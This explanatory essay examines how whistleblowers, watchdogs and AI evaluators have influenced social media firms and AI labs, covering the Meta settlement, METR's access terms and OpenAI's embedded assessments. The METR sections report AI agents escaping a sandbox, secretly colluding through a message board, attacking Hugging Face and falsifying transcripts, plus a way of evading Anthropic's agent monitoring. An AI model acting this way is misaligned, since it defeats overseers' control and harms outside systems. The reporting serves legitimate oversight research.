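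Apple and Google came closer to what Harris had asked for in 2018, when both added tools that show people how long they use their phones and let them set limits. Harris had probably made the idea more familiar, but two large Apple shareholders had also publicly asked for better controls for children that January.

### From *The Social Dilemma* to chatbots

Harris reached his largest audience as the main speaker in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary released in September 2020 that also featured other people who had helped build social media. Netflix said 38 million households watched it in the first four weeks. Facebook published a rebuttal, which said the company had already changed its feed in 2018 even though this cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. The film won attention, but no law or company policy can be traced to it.

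The center now works mostly on artificial intelligence. Its mission statement, on Charity Navigator's *Center for Humane Technology*, calls for liability, duties of care and whistleblower protections to apply to AI. It has also helped with lawsuits, including one by Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son took his own life. The center gave her lawyers technical advice. Character.AI and Google, which she also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

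Character.AI is in bankruptcy proceedings, where a group of state attorneys general has raised concerns about its safety practices and handling of sensitive information, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Tennessee Attorney General Fights to Protect Children and Consumers in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In October 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots that Garcia had campaigned for. The center's experts could explain to lawyers how a chatbot keeps a teenager talking, a direct use of Harris's original argument. Still, the families and their lawyers brought the cases, and other experts could have given similar advice.

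The center spends much more than most groups of this kind. ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology* lists 2024 expenses of $6.33 million and revenue of $3.58 million. In 2025 the center almost broke even, with revenue of $5.79 million and expenses of $5.81 million, according to Siviq, a website that publishes data from nonprofits' tax filings. It ended that year with about $6 million in net assets, roughly a year's spending. Its money comes mainly from donors, who have included the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder.

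### The Integrity Institute

Inside social media companies, "integrity" staff work against false information, harassment, election interference and other abuse. Massachi worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, and Allen worked on similar problems at Facebook and Instagram. According to the Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics' *Navigating Data Integrity and Digital Policy*, Allen left at the end of 2019 with the idea of an "open-source integrity team" that would serve every platform.

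The two men began planning the Institute in January 2021 and held a retreat for possible members that July (Brandeis University, 2022). This was before Haugen's disclosures, but the Institute gained from them. Her documents showed how often Facebook's managers had overruled the civic integrity team, and the Institute opened just as journalists wanted to hear from people who had done that work.

Massachi was less critical of Facebook than Haugen. According to P2P Foundation's *Integrity Institute*, he called integrity work "heroic" and said its staff had to "jump through a lot more hoops" than other teams, but he avoided attacking the company. This was partly for a practical reason: the Institute's members include current employees of the platforms, who might not join a group that regularly denounced their employers.

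Current employees also owe their companies confidentiality, so the Institute publishes general professional knowledge rather than what its members see at work. For example, it explains what a company should include when it assesses the risks of a recommendation algorithm. In one article, Allen explained why searching for eating disorders on Instagram is more harmful than searching on Google. An outsider could not easily have written that article, and it reveals no company's secrets. But general advice cannot show that a particular company knew about a danger and ignored it.

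According to the Integrity Institute's *Research*, the group has more than 600 members from over 80 companies in 23 countries. It helped the US Senate prepare for a hearing on child safety, and the European Commission cited its work extensively in guidance to platforms on protecting elections. In October 2025 it sent advice to the Commission on the EU's AI Act and to Ofcom, the British regulator, on online safety.

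The Commission's citations are better evidence of influence than most watchdog groups can show, because they connect the Institute's work to an official text. But the guidance consists of recommendations, and platforms can meet their legal duties in other ways. The Institute has influenced what regulators ask for, but platforms that changed their conduct as a result are much harder to find.

The Integrity Institute's finances are weaker than its reputation. According to its *About Us* page, it is supported by foundations and individuals and is independent of corporate funding from tech companies. The table shows its income and spending after it became a separate nonprofit in March 2023.

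| | March to December 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.03 million | $1.04 million |
| Expenses | $1.08 million | $1.63 million |
| Surplus or deficit | $1.95 million | −$0.59 million |
| Net assets at year end | $1.95 million | $1.35 million |

At the 2024 rate of loss, those assets would run out in early 2027. Donors had reserved more than half of them for particular purposes. The Institute also relies on big donors. According to the Siviq data, at least $2.75 million of the $4 million it raised in the two years came from donors who each gave more than 2% of the total.

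The following years were a bad time to look for new funders. Jackson (2025), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the US Information Integrity Field*, describes a field in disarray after the US government closed its aid agency and cut back its democracy programmes. Technology companies were also reducing their safety work, which is how the Institute's members earn their living. The Institute earned $71,211 in service fees in 2024, so it has a little income besides donations. Massachi no longer appears on its staff list, and its chief executive is now Alba Cruz-Hacker, who has a background in running nonprofits and other organisations. Allen still leads the research.

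### Haugen's documents

Haugen worked on a Facebook team that dealt with political misinformation, and left in May 2021. She gave copies of internal research and staff discussions to Congress, the Wall Street Journal and the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Going to the regulator carries some legal protection. The Journal began publishing its articles in September. Haugen identified herself publicly in October and testified to the Senate two days later.

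The research on teenage girls did Facebook the most damage. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three of them. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that some of the research involved just 40 teenagers. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

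These criticisms of the documents as science were fair, because asking teenagers what they think Instagram does to them cannot establish its actual effects. But the documents were much stronger as evidence of what Facebook's staff had found and discussed while the company was reassuring parents. That is the question in a deception lawsuit, which is why the documents had such a long effect.

The first result came two weeks after the Journal's series began, when Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. The documents had probably made the plan harder to defend, but 44 attorneys general had already asked Zuckerberg to drop it in May 2021.

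That November a bipartisan group of attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on young people. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the investigation followed newspaper stories, first in the Journal, that the company knew of the harm to teenagers. Dozens of states sued in 2023. Soon after Haugen testified, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who had spent years on asbestos cases, set up a law firm for the families of young social media users.

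The states might have investigated anyway, since many attorneys general were already worried and the states had the legal power to demand documents. Haugen's disclosures showed them that the research existed and gave them a public reason to ask for it. Without her, they would probably have started later and with a weaker case.

Haugen founded the nonprofit Beyond the Screen in September 2022. It planned an open database of the ways large technology companies fail in their duties to society, according to Reuters' *Facebook whistleblower launches nonprofit to solve social media harms* (2022). Experts, academics and litigators were to study the harms and find the best ways to prevent them, with help from a group called Project Liberty. The nonprofit's website now lists the project under "Previous projects", as a map of harms and of the product choices that could reduce them.

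The idea resembled what the Integrity Institute, which had hundreds of members, was already doing. Haugen's advantage had been the documents, which she could release only once.

### The youth-harm trials of 2026

By 2026, American courts had thousands of claims that social media had harmed young people. Judges picked a few as test cases, or bellwethers, so that both sides could learn how juries would react and what the other claims were worth. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, and Claims Journal (2026) report the main results.

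| 2026 | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico against Meta, over online predators | Jury set a $375 million penalty |
| March | A 20-year-old woman against Meta and Google, Los Angeles | Jury awarded $6 million; Meta is appealing |
| May | Federal test case due to start in June | Meta settled |
| July | A Florida teenager against four companies | Three companies settled; plaintiff dropped the case against Meta |
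| August | States against Meta, Oakland | Meta settled for up to $17.1 billion |
| September | Alabama against TikTok | TikTok settled for at least $100 million |
| October and November | Two teenagers against four companies, Los Angeles | All four settled on confidential terms |

The Oakland settlement came eight days into a trial that the states had expected to last until October. Meta, Facebook's parent company, admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to default limits for users under 18. Under the terms in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), teenagers get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must also stop sending them notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, ban cosmetic surgery filters and offer a feed without personalised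 ranking. If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta pays about $5 billion more.

A federal judge approved the deal on the day the states announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) called the changes more comprehensive than any that a court had ordered. Spread over ten years, though, the $17.1 billion comes to less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

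Former employees' evidence mattered in this case. The leading witness, former Facebook engineering director Arturo Béjar, told the jury that the company put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Meta settled a week later. James Steyer, who runs the children's media group Common Sense Media, attributed the settlement to the "devastating evidence" at the trial, the money at stake and a bill before the California legislature.

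Meta had other reasons to settle. It had lost two jury trials in March, and Zuckerberg would have had to testify. Meta said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely. Béjar's testimony must have added to the pressure, but nobody can say by how much. He has not founded a watchdog group. He warned parents not to read the settlement as an "all clear".

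Companies may also have settled some of the later cases because of their internal documents. Sarah Gardner, co-founder of the child-safety nonprofit Heat Initiative, thinks Snap settled in November to keep thousands of its documents out of court, though she is a long-standing critic of the company and was guessing at its motives. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences because it is hard to prove that a particular feature harmed a particular person, but they do not trust juries to follow the argument.

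### Which route changed the rules

The settlement is the clearest case of a changed rule, and it is most plausibly credited to Haugen's documents. The states mainly accused Meta of knowing about the harm and misleading the public. When he announced the deal, Washington, D.C.'s attorney general, Brian Schwalb, said that Meta's "own internal research" had confirmed that the platforms were harmful, according to News From The States. By 2026 the states had obtained many documents of their own, so Haugen's main contribution was starting the case.

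Harris's message has a weaker claim to credit for the settlement's terms. Several of them match what he had been asking for, especially the limits on notifications and the feed without personalised ranking, but many parents, researchers and campaigners wanted these too. The deal also does not cover infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts so that a feed never ends, as Stanford privacy researcher Jennifer King points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Harris, designed infinite scroll in 2006 and has said he regrets it. If the center had shaped the terms directly, a restriction on infinite scroll would have been an obvious one to include.

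The Integrity Institute may matter more in enforcing the deal. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and will report to a committee of attorneys general. Allen welcomed this but noted that the states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. The public may therefore never learn whether Meta's conduct has changed. Someone who has measured harm inside Facebook is well placed to spot such a problem and to tell the states what the auditor should ask for.

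The evidence that former employees influenced legislation is weaker than the evidence that they influenced court cases. Haugen testified to British and European lawmakers in the autumn of 2021, and the coverage probably helped those who wanted stricter rules. But the European Commission had proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published its draft online safety bill in May 2021. Both proposals, which later became law, came before she became publicly known.

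In the United States, Haugen's testimony made a federal law on children's online safety look likely. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The states got much of what the bill's supporters wanted through the Meta settlement instead. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports critics' concern that courts would have struck down some of the terms as unconstitutional if a law had imposed them. Lawsuits are useful to campaigners because a company can agree to limits that a legislature may not be able to impose, but a settlement binds only the companies that agree to it.

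### Do these groups exaggerate?

Historian Lee Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, accused many technology critics of "criti-hype", or taking companies' boasts about how well they can steer people and repeating them as warnings. On this view, *The Social Dilemma* flattered Facebook, because the company sells advertisers the power to influence behaviour.

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. This supports Tristan Harris's claim that ranking keeps people on the platforms, but counts against the larger claim in The Social Dilemma that it is reshaping their beliefs. However, the participants were adults and the experiment was short, so it cannot show what years of use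 do to teenagers. Harris argues that technology can do harm by exploiting people's weaknesses long before it overpowers their strengths. The evidence on time spent fits this claim, which is more modest than mind control.

In *The Prodigal Techbro*, Maria Farrell (2020) complained that former technology executives who announce a change of heart get attention and funding that people who had warned about the same harms for years never received. She argued that these executives rarely have to give up much, and that their story of being misled by the industry can excuse their own part in it. *The Social Dilemma* is open to this criticism, since many of its speakers had helped build what they condemned.

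Harris can answer that he raised his objections inside Google years before they made him famous. Raskin openly takes responsibility for infinite scroll, and a similar admission made Mark Lynas's case for GM crops a little more persuasive. Farrell's point about money and attention is harder to answer, because the center spends several times as much as the Integrity Institute, whose members still do the unglamorous work. That point applies much less to Haugen and Béjar, whose evidence was useful because only people who had worked inside Facebook could have supplied it.

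## METR and the terms of access to AI companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2022 as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent the following year. Unlike Frances Haugen, who copied Facebook's documents without permission and could release them only once, METR works with the companies' consent and can return for further access. In exchange, it has had to accept limits on what it sees and publishes.

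METR's stated purpose is to inform the public about the risks and abilities of advanced AI, and it does not campaign in the way that Finance Watch or Derek Webb did. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments. It still counts as a watchdog because it wants regular outside assessment across the industry and no AI lab can close it or rewrite its mandate, though any lab can stop giving it access.

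### Why testing from outside is not enough

Part of METR's work needs no special permission. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Anyone willing to pay for the computing could repeat this measurement on a released model.

The labs also use their most capable models themselves, sometimes long before they sell them. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why outsiders who examine only the finished model will miss a lot. Some of the worst failures could happen during internal use. The danger depends on how a company monitors and restricts a model as well as on the model itself. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave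 differently than it would elsewhere.

In March 2026, METR found flaws in Anthropic's systems, including one that someone testing a model over the internet could not have found. A METR employee had spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research nonprofit GovAI, changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a copy of its systems for outsiders to test, but labs change their systems constantly, so a copy might have lacked the flaw.

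For this kind of work, METR needs the lab's unreleased models, its logs, staff who can explain them, and a lot of computing power. It also needs the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which companies do not usually publish in full. Barnes and her colleagues know what to ask for, but their experience cannot replace any of these things. Ed Pierson could search a public database of malfunctions that airlines must report, but no comparable public record exists of what AI agents do inside the labs.

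In return for access, METR's staff must protect the labs' information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which company is involved. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. METR tells staff not to comment on labs using non-public information, and warns them that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. METR's researchers are among the few outsiders who know what the labs have not released, but they can tell the public about it only through official reports, on terms the labs have agreed to.

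### Who could cut what, from 2025 to May 2026

In 2025 METR tested unreleased models under a nondisclosure agreement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given METR and other evaluators early and near-final versions of its o3 model. METR also measured the time horizon of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams used their own methods to make a claim about a particular ability.

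The evaluators could choose their methods, but some agreements required METR to submit its reports to the company for review and approval. A company with that power can delay, change or block a report. When METR reported no concerns, readers could not tell whether it had found none or had been unable to report them.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response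 to their comments.

In the report, METR assessed whether a lab's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the labs' security and monitoring. METR expected agents to become more capable of doing this within months. Nobody could have reached this conclusion from public information alone, because it depended on the labs' unreleased models and on how closely each lab monitored them.

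The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it lost several interesting supporting details this way, without telling readers where. A company could also leave the project at any point before approving its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part.

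Companies' right to withdraw silently is the more serious weakness. A company that expects to look bad has the strongest reason to withdraw, so reports produced on these terms will tend to make the industry look safer than it is. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether another company withdrew.

METR also limited its own reporting. It says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. It resisted redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons does the public more harm, because a lab that knew it looked worse than its rivals would have a commercial reason to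 improve.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access in unusual detail.

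OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and its seven questions about what the agents did and why. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators were not asked to judge, among other things, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. The agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July was also out of scope. The investigators could therefore explain the agents' conduct but could say little about whether OpenAI had been careless.

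The team had two people from METR and one from Redwood. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited them back twice after they pointed out problems with the data, so they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August.

The extra visits gave the team much more evidence. At first it had about 285 transcripts, or records of what individual agents did, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. By the third visit OpenAI had supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the same message board. Allowing for overlap, the team examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not question the main model involved, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

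The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They estimated that they had seen a little over 90% of the relevant activity in the period. Agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the team found were small tests and easy to spot.

The transcripts often ran to millions of words, too much for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. Sol made errors that the team missed for some time, and its summaries often repeated the agents' point of view uncritically. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule this out. Another company's model might have been safer for at least part of the work, but any AI would have needed checking,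 and the team had little time for that.

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. A statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions.

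METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. The wish to be invited again may have mattered more than money. In a footnote, the team admits that its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the awareness that it might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, though it stands by its main conclusions. This admission is the best evidence that dependence on access softens what METR publishes, because METR had an incentive to play it down.

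By contrast, the NTSB has legal authority to investigate air accidents, so Boeing could not limit the agency's examination of the blowout to seven questions.

The public would have learned the outline of events without METR. OpenAI had already described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91 pages. METR added a detailed account by people who did not work for OpenAI, based on records they had examined themselves. It did not check OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication.

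### The promises and conditions of September 2026

After the break-in, the heads of the main AI companies said they would accept embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a lab for a period with some of an employee's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to them. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

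METR deserves some credit for Altman's promise of outside scrutiny. In three weeks at Anthropic, it had shown that a lab could let an outsider test its internal systems and that the outsider could find something useful. But Altman made the promise only after the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the public and the rest of the industry. Without METR, the attack would probably still have led to some such promise, though perhaps a vaguer one.

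Evaluators quickly set out what they thought the promise should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as staff of METR and of Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator. The letter asks for at least the following:

- Evaluators should be independent of the lab. They should have no other significant business with it and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
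- Each lab should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Labs should have only a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect trade secrets, customers, privacy, security and public safety.
- Labs should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, for example by suing them, and evaluators need funding that would survive such results.
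- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Many of the letter's signatories run organisations that would like this access, so they are partly asking on their own behalf. The conditions are still reasonable, and most resemble the rules that already apply to financial auditors.

Three days later, Charnock and colleagues published more detailed advice. They want assessors to start with how a lab monitors its own agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models have goals their developers did not intend. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production. The European Central Bank's inspectors, for instance, get a lockable office and read-only access to a bank's systems.

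The paper also gives reasons a lab might refuse. Assessors could overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor, which is why certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised. Assessors could also end up holding evidence that a court might demand. A judge once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. AI labs have good reason to worry about this after Meta's settlement with the states. As long as assessments are voluntary, labs that agree to them take on a legal risk that the others avoid.

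Charnock and colleagues suggest exit clauses that could let a lab withdraw before the findings come out. These would make assessments easier for labs to accept but much less useful, and would repeat the main weakness of METR's May report.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and then to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

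The table compares the known terms with GovAI's recommendations. The details come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
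| Duration | Continuous | Apollo: four months, with six staff. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | The same as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Agreed models, records and staff. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Redaction | Sensitive information only, never because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo: confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: trade secrets and other non-public information |
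| Public reports | Detailed, at least every three months | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: one |
| Unresolved concerns | To the board, and to a government body if the board fails to act | Transluce: to executives, then to the board's safety committee |

The terms for talking to staff are stricter still. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

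Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

A rule of this kind has a good reason behind it, since employees can be wrong and a casual remark can mislead. But it makes the assessors much less useful to an employee with a worrying story. Someone outside the approved list would have to let OpenAI know about the conversation, and someone on the list would have to hope that OpenAI confirmed an embarrassing fact. These rules would discourage people like Ed Pierson, who complained about Boeing's factory. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots."

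Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The main reason for working inside a lab is to study risks that arise before release, so the public will not see Transluce's findings on the models for which its access matters most. The full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to act on them. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

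Goodfire fits the letter's idea of an independent evaluator least well. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer suggests some independence, but the work is better described as help for OpenAI than as a check on it.

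Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme and considers the four groups credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. His conclusion is hard to dispute, because people who cannot use the chat system or talk to most staff do not have the same access as an employee.

OpenAI responded that embedded assessments have no established standards yet. A spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and will share what it learns. The company said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use an existing process to get OpenAI to confirm information they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.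 By agreement with OpenAI, Transluce intends to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details.

The argument soon moved from the terms to how OpenAI was applying them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said in early December that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, and they know about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work in public. That is an improvement on the silent exits of the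 May report.

### What access has achieved

METR has used its access to learn things that nobody else outside the labs could. The clearest recent example is its assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research by October 2026. Measuring this requires knowing how a lab's researchers work and what its models do for them. NPR reports that the assessment, which described a significant speed-up, raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. It also prompted calls for new regulation.

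That means METR has achieved the first step of the yardstick, attention, and has some claim to the second, a place on the agenda. It is too early to credit it with a law. METR gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office, and the EU's code of practice asks AI companies to use independent external evaluators. But many others also wanted external evaluation, and nothing in the code can be traced to METR alone.

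There is stronger evidence that METR has influenced the companies' conduct. It found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, giving Anthropic the chance to fix them before an agent exploited them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both invited it back. But because the labs' monitoring is confidential, outsiders mostly cannot verify how much it has improved.

Barnes's years at OpenAI probably helped METR ask the right questions, but they were not essential for getting access to the labs. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, came from academic research, not an AI lab, and OpenAI gave his group a longer placement than it gave Transluce. The labs seem to want evaluators with technical skill and a reputation for discretion, which people who never worked at a lab can also have.

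AI companies also depend on evaluators to some extent. A lab that gives METR access hopes to be believed, and people will believe METR only as long as it is free to criticise. This gives evaluators bargaining power, which they have used to win the right to publish their terms of access. They have made less progress on redaction. The four companies could remove any non-public information about themselves from the May report, and OpenAI could do the same in August. OpenAI gave Apollo better terms by promising not to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable, but it can still remove confidential evidence behind those findings.

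Evaluators could also bargain by refusing to take part. But if METR declined an invitation because the terms were bad, the public would lose whatever the evaluation might have revealed, and the lab could invite someone less demanding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if labs ignore their findings when making decisions.

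A legal duty would change this, because a lab could no longer refuse scrutiny. Illinois has partly created such a duty with a law called SB 315, which requires large AI developers to have an outside organisation audit them every year. The company hires the auditor, which checks whether the company complies with the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework.

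## Former OpenAI staff who contested the company's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and state officials have legal power over charities, so the former employees who objected to the company's restructuring and their allies asked those officials to intervene. They didn't need OpenAI's permission to do this, whereas evaluators such as METR and Apollo can study an AI lab only if it gives them access.

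### A company controlled by a nonprofit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The founders worried that a commercial company, Google in particular, would build AGI first.

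Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, far too little to pay for the computing power it needed. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's board kept full control of it. Investors' profits were capped, at 100 times the original sum for Microsoft's first investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would also decide what to do with AGI. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

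The board used its control in November 2023 to remove Altman as chief executive, but nearly all the staff backed him and he soon returned. Late in 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company. That December OpenAI announced a plan to make the subsidiary a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold some of its shares and fund work in health care, education and science.

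### The open letter

On 17 April 2025, opponents of the restructuring wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. Their letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), took its title from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation and gave the campaign its name. Page Hedley, who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, organised it with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which the litigator Tyler Whitmer had founded in 2024, and Encode, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy. Neither group had a past with OpenAI.

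Nine other former employees signed, along with law professors and three Nobel laureates, including Geoffrey Hinton. So did the Center for Humane Technology and Arturo Béjar, who later testified against Meta. Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, told NBC DFW that the company might one day build technology "that could get us all killed."

The legal argument started from the rule that a charity's directors have a special duty to its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and building AGI was only one way of pursuing it. Controlling a leading AI company served that purpose better than money could, because no sum would buy the nonprofit the same influence again. Giving up control would therefore damage the purpose even at a fair price, so the board had no legal power to do it. The letter compared such a sale to a nuclear-safety charity selling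 control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

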